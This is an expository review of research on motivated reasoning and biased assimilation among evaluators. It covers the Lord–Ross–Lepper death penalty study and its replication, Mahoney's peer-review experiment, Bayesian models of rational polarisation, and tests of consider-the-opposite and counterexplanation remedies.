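# Does Considering Rival Interpretations Reduce Motivated Reasoning in Evaluators?

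## What is motivated reasoning, and how does it show in people who judge evidence?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. It is a practical problem for evaluators, meaning anyone whose task is to judge evidence, a claim or a piece of work. Evaluators include journal peer reviewers, intelligence analysts, doctors choosing between diagnoses, human feedback labellers (people paid to rate or compare AI outputs, often to produce training data), and reviewers of safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). All of them may judge evidence less critically when it fits what they already think. One proposed remedy is to have them consider a rival interpretation before they decide. A rival interpretation is a different account of the same evidence that would change the verdict if it were right.

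### Wanting an answer and wanting the right answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both influence which beliefs and rules of thumb a person uses, but accuracy goals favour those that seem most appropriate, while directional goals favour those most likely to produce the desired answer.

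Kunda argues that people with a directional goal try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. But their search for evidence is biased. A student who wants to believe she will succeed academically recalls her past successes more readily than her failures, perhaps adds a theory about why her personality suits study, and feels entitled to the conclusion. She doesn't notice that she also knows things that would support the opposite conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from two colleagues, called this an "illusion of objectivity". Considering a rival interpretation could help because people often already know the contrary evidence but haven't been asked to recall it.

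Making evaluators care more about being right is sometimes enough to reduce motivated reasoning. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, though in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's versions this worked only when people knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. In other experiments, appeals to be accurate did not reduce the bias. In one case, people who expected to justify a prediction did worse because they thought harder and gave more weight to irrelevant details. Kunda argues that motivation helps only people who have a better strategy, recognise it as better and can use it when they need it. Instructions to consider alternatives are meant to supply that strategy.

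Confirmation bias is broader than motivated reasoning. It means seeking, reading or weighting evidence in favour of what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. Critics of the early research on motivation argued in the 1970s that people might draw flattering conclusions only because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, had 94 people state a belief about a study's outcome and then read a report of it. Participants rated the methodology more highly when the result matched their stated belief. That could happen without any stake in the subject, but people who have just made a prediction may well want it to come true, so this design does not fully rule out motivation.

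The remedy for biased judgment probably depends on its cause. An evaluator who never thought of the alternative may only need a reminder, while one who wants a particular answer can use the same reminder to rehearse objections to the alternative. Most experiments cannot distinguish these causes, so researchers often use the neutral term "biased assimilation" for judging evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's prior belief and weaker when it does not.

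### Where bias gets into a judgment

Bias in search affects what an evaluator chooses to look for, in the files or in memory, so an evaluation can go wrong before the evaluator reads anything.

The next step is interpretation, and ambiguous data allow more than one reading. In *Publication Prejudices*, the psychologist Mahoney (1977) deliberately created an ambiguous graph, in which one curve was higher than another but sloped downwards. Readers who focus on the height will reach the opposite conclusion from those who focus on the slope.

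Two people who agree on what a result shows may still disagree about how much weight to give it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, reported two experiments on how people weigh arguments. Participants spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. Long scrutiny is reasonable in a reviewer, but they did not scrutinize arguments they agreed with as closely.

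Motivated reasoning can enter, lastly, when an evaluator decides to stop looking. Kunda discusses a theory by Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues in which people "freeze" the process of proposing and testing hypotheses at some moment, and their goals help determine when. An evaluator who stops as soon as the comfortable answer looks adequate, but keeps looking when it doesn't, will produce a lopsided record even if each step was honest.

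### The capital punishment experiment

In the best-known demonstration of biased assimilation, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave the same evidence to 48 undergraduates with firm views on the death penalty, so differences in how they searched for evidence could not affect the results (*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*). Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and reported its protocol and figures in an appendix.

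The original researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students in class and picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment. All 48 had given strong and consistent answers about the penalty itself, whether it deters murder and what the research showed. Each student then read about two invented studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether the penalty deters murder. In the version that Guess and Coppock reused, one study compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty, and the other compared rates in 14 states before and after they adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither method's weaknesses could explain the overall pattern.

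In each session, the student read a card giving only the result of a study and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. A second card described the method and gave criticisms of it. The student then rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining these ratings, and rated the change in their views again. Finally, the student repeated all these steps with the opposing study.

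The table gives the average ratings from 1979 beside those from the repetition, which Guess and Coppock ran online in 2014 with 118 people.

| Raters | Question | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, 24 supporters | How well conducted | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1979, 24 supporters | How convincing | 1.4 | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1979, 24 opponents | How well conducted | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
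| 1979, 24 opponents | How convincing | −2.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 2014, 50 supporters | How well conducted | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| 2014, 50 supporters | How convincing | 4.00 | −0.10 | 4.10 |
| 2014, 68 opponents | How well conducted | −0.56 | 2.25 | −2.81 |
| 2014, 68 opponents | How convincing | −1.54 | 0.68 | −2.22 |

All four gaps in the 1979 study were statistically significant, and the replication closely reproduced them. Lord and colleagues described people as accepting agreeable evidence "at face value", which seems too strong for the 1979 opponents. These opponents rated the quality of even the study supporting their own side slightly negatively, though they rated the opposing study much lower.

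After seeing only the results, both camps reported that their attitudes had moved with the evidence. Supporters reported moving 1.3 points towards capital punishment after the favourable study and 0.7 away from it after the unfavourable one, and opponents reported moving 0.4 and 0.9 points in the same directions. After reading the details and criticisms, however, supporters reported that the unfavourable study had moved them 0.7 points towards the death penalty, and opponents reported that the favourable one had moved them 0.9 against it. Taking both studies together, supporters said they had become more supportive by 1.5 points and opponents more opposed by 1.7. For the individual studies, then, the camps reported moving apart only after they had read the details and objections. This fits Kunda's view that people need material to build a justification, although the experiment did not test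 that explanation.

### Did the two camps really move apart?

The students reported their own change, which is a weak measure. Someone who has just spent ten minutes finding fault with a study may say that it pushed them the other way when their position has not changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to see how general the effect was. They found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues, and on capital punishment they also found polarisation in *reported* change. Researchers can instead measure attitudes before and after and calculate the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did so has found the camps moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation, a shift from a moderate position to a more extreme one, occurs but is infrequent. Both can be true if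 a few individuals polarise and the average does not.

The 1979 design also lacked a comparison group, because every student read the same mixed pair of studies. Guess and Coppock's main paper, first circulated as a preprint (Guess and Coppock, 2018), reports three experiments that randomly assigned people to different information.

- **Capital punishment.** 686 people online read two reports each, in one of six combinations of favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive findings. Going from two unfavourable reports to two favourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike. Support for the penalty itself moved less, by an estimated 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.
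- **Minimum wage.** 1,169 people watched two videos each. Two videos in favour of a rise lifted the preferred minimum by about $1.40 among people who already wanted a high one and by $0.60 among those who wanted a low one, though the second estimate is shaky.
- **Gun control.** 2,122 people in a nationally representative American sample took part roughly ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The information barely moved an index of their policy views. Evidence against gun control did reduce support for stricter laws among people who had favoured them, by 7 or 8 percentage points.

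(The participant counts for the first two, and the 0.23, come from the paper's published *Errata*, which do not change its conclusions.) Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the information and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock concede that averages can hide individuals whose attitudes moved against the information. Still, the 1979 conclusion looks wrong as a description of what usually happens to attitudes.

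The 1979 finding that people's ratings of evidence depend on their prior beliefs replicated almost unchanged 35 years later. Guess and Coppock point out that ratings and attitudes can diverge, since a person can call a study poor and still shift towards its conclusion. In research on voters, attitudes are what matter, so the failure of polarisation to replicate is good news. But an evaluator's job is to produce a score or recommendation, so the effect on ratings, which did replicate, matters more.

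### Reviewers and scientists

Mahoney studied professional judges of evidence rather than students with opinions on the death penalty. He asked 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a journal committed to behaviourist psychology, to referee a short manuscript. It addressed whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their own interest in it. Critics of behaviourism said that it does, and behaviourists disagreed.

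Mahoney randomly assigned the reviewers to five versions of a manuscript with the same introduction and methods. In one, the results favoured the behaviourist side. In another, he swapped the labels on the curves so that equally clear data pointed the other way. A third had no results. The last two had ambiguous results, with a discussion section that favoured the behaviourist side in one and opposed it in the other. He got 67 reviews back and scored them from 0 to 6.

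Reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they did not, although the methods were described identically. The ratings for scientific contribution were 4.3 and 2.4. The ratings for the recommendation to publish were 3.2 and 1.8, roughly the difference between "accept with moderate revisions" and "reject or revise heavily". The groups barely differed in how they rated the relevance of the topic.

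Mahoney's most telling result came from an error he had overlooked in the manuscript. The text described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and a table then showed twelve children. Of the reviewers who read congenial results, 25% noticed the error, compared with 71.4% of those who read uncongenial results. Given the group sizes, that is 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14.

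The groups were small, and Mahoney inferred his reviewers' beliefs from their connection with the journal instead of asking them. The difference in methods ratings was significant only in the planned comparison of the two groups, not across all five. Agreement between reviewers on the recommendation was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though they had predicted 0.72, so the recommendations contained a lot of noise in addition to any bias. The ambiguous versions got the worst recommendations whichever way the discussion leaned, so the reviewers' beliefs were not the only influence.

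EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a later, larger experiment by Emerson and colleagues, which also found that reviewers detected errors unequally. In it, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a clinical trial, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. This preference for positive results need not involve prior beliefs. It can't easily explain Mahoney's result, because both of his clear-cut versions reported a definite effect, but it shows that finding errors unequally doesn't by itself prove motivated reasoning.

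*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) is the study of scientists that most closely matches the 1979 experiment. It reports a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and a survey experiment with practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with what they already believed. Among the graduate students, the size of this effect depended on how strongly they held the belief. Scientific training therefore does not remove the tendency, but these results don't show whether it reduces it, because there was no comparison group of laypeople.

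### The remedies, and how to score them

The proposed remedies all present the evaluator with a competing account, but they differ in who produces it. The easiest is an instruction called consider-the-opposite, which tells people to ask how they would judge the evidence had it pointed the other way, or why their view might be wrong. Psychologists first tested it on the capital punishment materials in 1984. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a procedure from intelligence work, takes more effort. An analyst compares hypotheses with items of evidence in a table and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence *against* it. Someone else can also supply the opposing argument, such as a colleague acting as a critic. In the AI version, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for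 a single answer, usually one assigned at random.

Bayes' rule gives a way to say what a rival interpretation should do to a judgment. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a reviewer gives a hypothesis a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees a test result that she thinks had a 60% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and her probability rises to about 43%. But she may have put the chance of the result if the hypothesis is false at 20% only because she couldn't think of another explanation for the result. If a rival interpretation persuades her that this chance should be 50%, the ratio drops to 1.2 and her probability rises only to about 23%. A reviewer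 who doesn't consider the rival interpretation won't examine her estimate of how likely the result is if the hypothesis is false.

Two equally good studies with opposite findings should cancel out, because a likelihood ratio of 3 multiplied by one of 1/3 is 1, which leaves beliefs unchanged. Biased assimilation means using a larger ratio for the welcome study than for the unwelcome one. Whether this is always a mistake is a separate question, because Bayes' rule does not determine which ratios a person should start with.

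Researchers need a score to tell whether a remedy improves judgments or only changes them. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that prove right. If a calibrated analyst says "80% sure" about 100 judgments, about 80 of them will be right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with outcomes coded as 1 or 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

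Both scores need a known outcome. The capital punishment studies and Mahoney's manuscript were invented, so they have no true quality to compare the ratings with. The impossible group of eight children is an exception because it was a real error in the manuscript, and the reviewers who caught it were mostly those who disliked the results.

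## When is it a bias to rate unwelcome evidence as weak?

Suppose that, after some training, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rate the same study more alike than they did before. If the gap between their ratings came from bias, the training has helped. But people who know something about a subject should find some results harder to believe than others, and if the gap came from that knowledge, the training has taught them to ignore it. Lord and colleagues saw this problem in 1979. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that Lord and colleagues had "no real quarrel" with people who think better of studies that fit their expectations, and noted that anyone should be sceptical of a report of a herbal cure for cancer. So nobody can say whether a remedy for motivated reasoning works until they can tell bias from the sensible use of prior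 knowledge.

### Two fair readers and one study

Take a hypothesis H and a study that reports that H is false. Two readers agree about how such studies work. They think this one is sound with probability 0.7, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unsound one does no better than a coin toss. They disagree only about H, which the first reader gives a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.)

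The probability that the study would report H false is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22 if H is true, and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28, for both readers. The first reader's odds on H fall from 4 to about 1.13, which is a probability of 0.53. The second reader's odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.07, which is also a probability of about 0.07.

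The report also changes how likely both readers think it is that the study is sound. The first reader expected a sound study to support H. Given her beliefs, a sound study had only a 26% chance of giving this report (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) and an unsound one had a 50% chance, so her probability that the study is sound falls from 0.70 to 0.55. The second reader's probability rises to 0.78, because given his beliefs a sound study had a 74% chance of giving the report.

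They now rate the same study 23 points apart, although neither wants H to be true or false and both followed Bayes' rule. Their beliefs about H also moved in the same direction, and the gap between them shrank from 0.60 to 0.46.

Now give them a second, independent study of the same kind, which reports that H is true.

| Probability that... | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| H is true, before any study | 0.80 | 0.20 |
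| H is true, after the study against it | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| H is true, after both studies | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| the study against H is sound, after both | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| the study for H is sound, after both | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The readers finish with the same beliefs they started with, yet each thinks the study they agree with is much more likely to be sound. Replications of the capital punishment experiment found much the same pattern, in which people rated the study they agreed with higher but their attitudes did not move apart. A gap in ratings is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning.

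The first reader has already used her belief in H to mark the unwelcome study down to 0.55. If she then treats 0.55 as a fact about the study and weighs its result accordingly, she counts her belief twice and ends at 0.61 instead of 0.53. If both readers mark each of the two opposing studies from their starting beliefs and then weigh them by those marks, the same mistake polarises them, moving the first from 0.80 to 0.87 and the second from 0.20 to 0.13. Lord and colleagues likewise criticised their students for using their ratings to strengthen the beliefs behind them, not for rating the studies differently.

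Suppose a reviewer marks a paper down partly because she doubts its conclusion. If the editor has the same doubt and treats her mark as an independent verdict on the methods, the editor mistakenly counts the doubt twice, even though the reviewer's reasoning was fine.

### Can fair readers move apart?

The two readers above could not polarise without a mistake, because they agreed on the likelihood ratio. Jern and colleagues worked out when this holds in general, assuming that two people agree on how the relevant quantities depend on each other and differ only in their starting beliefs. If their disagreements bear on the evidence only through H, their beliefs must move in the same direction. If they also disagree about another factor that affects the evidence, their beliefs can move in opposite directions without a mistake.

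The other factor in one of their examples is expert opinion. Alice gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the death penalty deters murder, but only 0.2 to the claim that most experts believe it does. Bob gives these claims probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Both think that if the experts are right, a study finds the truth 90% of the time, and that if the experts are wrong, their prejudices spoil the research and studies come out either way equally often. Alice and Bob read two studies that conflict. Conflicting results are much more likely if the experts are wrong, and Alice and Bob each believe that the experts disagree with them, so each takes the conflict as support for their own view. Alice rises from 0.80 to about 0.88 and Bob falls from 0.20 to about 0.12. The two readers in the previous example reached almost the same probabilities by double counting, so we cannot tell from the size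 of a shift whether someone reasoned badly.

Another example from Jern and colleagues is closer to safety review. In an experiment by Plous (1991), supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that had been safely contained, and each side became more confident in its own view. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect breakdowns even in a safe plant and look at whether the plant contained them, while opponents may think that a safe plant doesn't break down. If so, the two sides disagree about what a near miss means, and their increased confidence need not come from wishful thinking.

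These are possible explanations, and Jern and colleagues do not claim that participants in the old experiments actually reasoned this way. Their account does not fit one detail of the 1979 data, because supporters who read the studies in one of the two orders became slightly *more* confident after the unfavourable study. It also does not explain why, in some later experiments, views moved apart only among people with strong beliefs.

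So they ran an experiment on a subject in which nobody had a stake. They told 417 people online about a patient with one of four made-up diseases, which fell into two classes, and showed them how common each disease was. Participants judged which class was more likely, then saw two conflicting test results and judged again. In one condition, one result pointed to a common disease in the favoured class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. The result for the rare disease was probably a false alarm, so participants should have become more confident. In a second condition, the results should have made them less confident, and in a third, the results should have made no difference.

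People shifted in the predicted directions, but many responded incorrectly. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident in the condition where they should have, compared with 22% in the condition where the results should have made no difference. Without that question, the most common response in the first condition was to become *less* confident. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support", which seems right. These findings show that people can polarise for good reasons and without any motive, but they can't show how often people do so on subjects they care about.

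This argument can justify only some polarisation. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that under the standard rules a person's current belief must equal her own best estimate of what she will rationally believe later. Alice meets this requirement. She becomes more confident if the two studies conflict, but two unfavourable studies would lower her confidence to about 0.54, and her average confidence across all the results she might read is still 0.80. If she could tell in advance that reading the file would make her more confident, she should already be more confident. *Rational Polarization* applies this point to Jern and colleagues, though it goes on to reject the standard assumptions and defend predictable polarisation as rational. At least on the standard assumptions, background knowledge cannot justify a change in belief whose direction the evaluator could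 predict before opening the file.

### Experiments that try to isolate the motive

Many experiments on political bias either give people identical methods with opposite results, as Mahoney did with his reviewers, or attribute the same information to different parties. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that neither design usually isolates the effect of political motivation. Switching a result changes both whether the reader likes it and how plausible it is given the reader's other beliefs. Random assignment does not separate these effects, because both change together.

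Motivated and unmotivated people can respond to the same information in the same way, so their responses don't reveal which they are. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace this problem back to Koehler's work on scientists and cite Druckman and McGrath (2019), who called it "observational equivalence". Motivated reasoning may still be common, but most of the familiar evidence for it would look much the same if people were unmotivated.

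One solution is to give people information from which an unmotivated person would learn nothing. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime, refugees and gun laws. For each question, participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then got a message saying either that the true answer was above their number or that it was below. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to say how likely it was to be the truthful one.

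A participant who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below her number should expect either source to say "above" half the time. The message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and it should not change her trust in the source, however strong her opinions are. Thaler writes a motivated reasoner's belief as Bayes' rule with an extra term:

log-odds that the source is truthful = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × pull of the motive

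The design makes the middle term zero. A Bayesian also has φ = 0, and so never updates. If people trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, the last term is the natural explanation.

Participants rated messages favouring their own party's position as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages against it (standard error 0.6). Trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. The partisan gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants also revised their answers after these useless messages, more often away from the average person's answer than towards it. A preregistered replication a year later found the same pattern.

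This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists and is not just an effect of prior knowledge, though nine points is a moderate effect. The design also depends on people reporting their midpoints accurately, but Thaler checked for misreporting and found it unlikely to explain the results. Little and Nunnari point out a bigger limitation, which is that real information rarely comes as a statement that the truth is above or below one's guess.

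Little and Nunnari wanted a test that works with ordinary political information, so they based one on the order in which people receive it. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, and the product does not depend on their order. But the order will matter if people read an argument differently because they already know which answer they want.

In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans judged real ballot proposals. They saw an argument for or against each proposal and learned which party's politicians supported the proposal, in random order. The familiar signs of bias appeared. People rated arguments on their own side about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party rather than the other party raised their support by nearly 12 points. But the endorsement had no larger effect when it came before the argument. The estimated difference was slightly negative,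 and the data rule out an increase much above one point.

In the second experiment, another 1,500 people had to write an argument for or against each proposal, with a bonus for persuasive writing. Little and Nunnari chose each person's side at random and revealed it either before or after the person read the information. Among people who learned their side afterwards, those arguing for a proposal ended up about 7 points more supportive than those arguing against it. Among people who knew their side while they read, the difference was nearly 12 points, or 4.7 points larger. Having a case to make therefore seems to have changed how people took in the information, although a direct test of memory found no clear difference.

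The first experiment does not show that partisans are free of motivated reasoning, because the proposals had no strong party associations and a motive that had distorted someone's beliefs before the experiment would not produce an order effect. Still, the contrast between the two experiments suggests that a reviewer who only scores a paper may be better placed to judge it fairly than one who knows before reading which side she will have to defend. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a proper test has to manipulate the desire itself and that earlier experiments had not cleanly done so. Assigning people a side and paying them to win comes fairly close to such a test, though wanting to win an argument isn't the same as wanting the conclusion to be true.

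Work from 2026 suggests that motives have less influence when the evidence is clear. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a national survey that was under way when a video came out from the British "Partygate" scandal, about government gatherings during Covid restrictions. Even supporters of the governing party then rated the government's performance lower. Fair readers would also respond to evidence this strong, so the finding doesn't identify a motive, but it suggests that partisans could not simply explain the video away. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) reports that when people judge whether news is true, they show more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones.

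*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* (2026) describes two large experiments in which information about a policy made people rely less on party endorsements, but thinking harder alone did not. People may use an endorsement as a clue when they know little else about the policy. If so, telling them to think harder gives them no other information to use.

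### Which score should a remedy improve?

Researchers could judge a remedy by whether people treat matched evidence equally, by the gap between opposing camps, by calibration, or by accuracy against a known answer. A remedy can do well on the first three measures and still make every evaluator less accurate.

Suppose two camps of reviewers judge 100 claims, half of which are true. The first camp tends to believe them, and gives the true ones a probability of 0.9 and the false ones 0.4. The second camp tends to doubt them, and gives the true ones 0.6 and the false ones 0.1. The camps are 0.3 apart on every claim, but both can tell true claims from false ones, and each has a Brier score of 0.085. Then a trainer persuades everyone that every question has two sides, and they all start answering 50%. The gap between the camps disappears. Calibration becomes perfect, because exactly half of the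 claims they rate at 50% are true. They also treat matched evidence equally, because they now ignore all of it. But the Brier score rises to 0.25 for both camps, about three times as bad as before.

Equal treatment is the easiest of these to test, since it needs only two versions of a report with opposite results, but the fair readers in the first example would fail it. The researcher can partly solve this by asking how sound the study is *before* revealing the result. Both readers then answer 0.70, and a gap at that stage can't be a reaction to the result. Planted errors also help. Prior knowledge can justify checking a surprising paper more carefully, but the impossible number of children in Mahoney's manuscript was just as wrong in the version his reviewers liked.

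The gap between camps is easy to measure but needs the most care to interpret. It can shrink because both sides have moved closer to the truth, or because both have accepted the same bad argument. It can also grow when everyone reasons well, as with Alice and Bob.

Thaler found that when people gave a range they were 50% sure contained the answer, it did so less than half the time, and partisans did worse. A remedy that widened those ranges to the right size would correct people's overconfidence, but it would not necessarily bring their best guesses closer to the truth, so studies need to measure accuracy as well as calibration.

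That leaves accuracy, which is the purpose of an evaluator. When nobody knows the answer, researchers can partly substitute for it by calculating what an unbiased person should conclude and measuring how far people's conclusions are from that. *Bayesian or biased?* did this for political beliefs. This method shows whether people used new evidence properly, but someone who starts with a badly wrong belief can update perfectly and still be wrong.

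Researchers can also include some studies that are clearly better than others and check whether people still rate the better ones higher after the remedy. The reviewers who answered 50% to everything would fail that check.

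## Does telling people to consider the opposite make them fairer?

Two of the three researchers behind the 1979 capital punishment experiment later tried to correct the bias they had found. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several errors of judgment all arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, asking people to be fair should do little good, since most probably think they already are, and getting them to imagine the opposite should help more.

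Lord and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with 150 participants in all. One was again about the death penalty, and the other was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

### People with strong views on the death penalty

The participants in the capital punishment experiment were strongly for or against the penalty. As in 1979, they judged evidence on whether it deters murder, but this time the researchers gave them advice. The psychologist Tom Stafford quotes both versions of the advice in *How to overcome bias*. The researchers told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", and to think of themselves as a judge or juror with a duty to weigh everything impartially. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same high or low ratings "had exactly the same study produced results on the other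 side of the issue".

Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that murder rates were higher in states with it than in neighbouring states without it. She objects that neighbouring states differ in many other ways. If she follows the second instruction, she asks whether she would have raised this objection if murder rates had been lower in the states with the death penalty. The objection is equally good in both cases, so she should either hold it against both results or drop it. The first instruction gives her no such test, so she can raise the objection and still believe she is being impartial.

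Stafford reports that people who were trying to be fair and impartial showed the same biases as the students in the original experiment. People who considered the opposite no longer rated the studies they agreed with above the others, and their views did not become more extreme. The result for ratings matters more, because the gap in ratings is the part of the 1979 findings that later researchers could reproduce.

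In their abstract, Lord and colleagues claim only that considering the opposite had a "greater corrective effect" than the appeal to be fair. Stafford goes further, writing that participants who considered the opposite "completely overcame" biased assimilation. The weaker claim is safer because the 150 people were spread over two experiments and several conditions. Each group was therefore small, and a moderate bias could have remained without reaching statistical significance.

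Participants might also have equalised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Lord and colleagues answered that the appeal to be fair put more pressure on participants to look unbiased, yet did less to equalise their ratings. That is a good argument, but it doesn't settle the matter, because someone who wants to please a researcher by being fair still has to work out what fair ratings would look like. Participants told to consider the opposite were nearly told this, since they were asked whether they would have given the same ratings to the opposite result.

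### Equal ratings and accurate ratings

The instruction to consider the opposite pushes people towards giving equal ratings to studies that agree with them and studies that don't, which even a fair reader with background knowledge would not do by default. In the earlier example, the reader who leaned towards H gave a study that contradicted her a 0.55 chance of being sound, and would have given it 0.78 had it agreed with her. If she considers the opposite, she will notice that gap and may feel she ought to close it.

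If she closes the gap by going back to 0.70, her estimate before she saw the result, the instruction will have kept her from counting her belief in H twice when she weighs the study. But 0.55 was a better estimate of whether this particular study is sound, because it used more of what she knew.

The 1984 result shows that a short instruction can change how people with strong views rate evidence, but it can't show that the new ratings were more accurate.

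A better strategy worked and an appeal to motives didn't, so Stafford concludes that people want the truth and only lack a method for finding it.

But Kunda's motivated reasoner, who needs a justification that looks sound to an outsider, would probably respond the same way. Telling her to be fair leaves her justification intact, while asking her about the opposite result exposes a flaw that a neutral observer would see. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which instruction helps than of why people were biased.

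### Testing an impression of someone's personality

The other 1984 experiment dealt with biased hypothesis testing, which means looking for evidence in a way that favours the hypothesis. Someone checking whether a stranger is outgoing might ask what he enjoys about parties. Almost anyone can give an outgoing-sounding answer, so the answer is weak evidence. Asking when he prefers to be alone could bring out evidence that he isn't outgoing. This bias affects how people look for evidence, whereas the death penalty experiment concerned how people weighed evidence they already had.

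People rarely have a stake in whether a stranger is outgoing, so this experiment is better evidence about confirmation bias than about motivated reasoning. Lord and colleagues again found that considering the opposite reduced the bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

The researchers also used the materials to prompt people to consider the opposite, designing them to make the opposite possibility more noticeable. This too worked better than the appeal to fairness. An instruction works only if evaluators remember it and honestly try to follow it, and an evaluator who wants one answer may not try very hard. If the form or file in front of her already contains the other possibility, she doesn't have to think of it herself, though she can still dismiss it.

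### Arguing against one's own answer

Earlier researchers had tried similar techniques on people with much less reason to prefer one answer. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to list arguments against an answer they had chosen. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reports that this made people less confident that the answer was correct. The suggested explanation is that people neglect evidence against their choice, which makes them overconfident. The participants may have wanted their answers to be right, but that is a weaker motive than a conviction about the death penalty.

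Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were overconfident. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, says she is 80% sure of each answer and gets 65 right. Her Brier score is 0.25. If listing counterarguments lowers her confidence to 65%, her score improves to about 0.23, even though her answers are the same. Now suppose a second person is also 80% sure of each answer but gets 80 right, for a score of 0.16. The same drop to 65% worsens his score to about 0.18. An organisation that wants to use the technique should therefore first check whether its evaluators are overconfident.

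The psychologist Craig Anderson studied beliefs that people keep after learning that the evidence for them was false. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of social theories*, gave participants two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some participants then wrote an explanation of the relationship. The study included a debriefing, in which researchers told participants that the evidence was not real. Anderson (1982), in *Inoculation and counterexplanation*, concluded from this research that making up a causal explanation helps an unwarranted belief survive.

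His counterexplanation technique has people explain the opposite relationship as well. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) describes a recent version. The researchers repeat that the study was invented, point out that the opposite hypothesis might be true, and ask participants to write at least three arguments for it, giving one as an example. In an alternative called counter-speech, the researchers supply all three arguments and ask participants to consider them.

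This set-up has an advantage over the death penalty experiments because it has a correct answer. Invented case studies are not evidence, so a participant's belief should return to what it was before she read them. But few people care whether bold firefighters do better, so success with this technique would show that people can let go of a belief they formed minutes ago, which is easier than letting go of one they want to keep.

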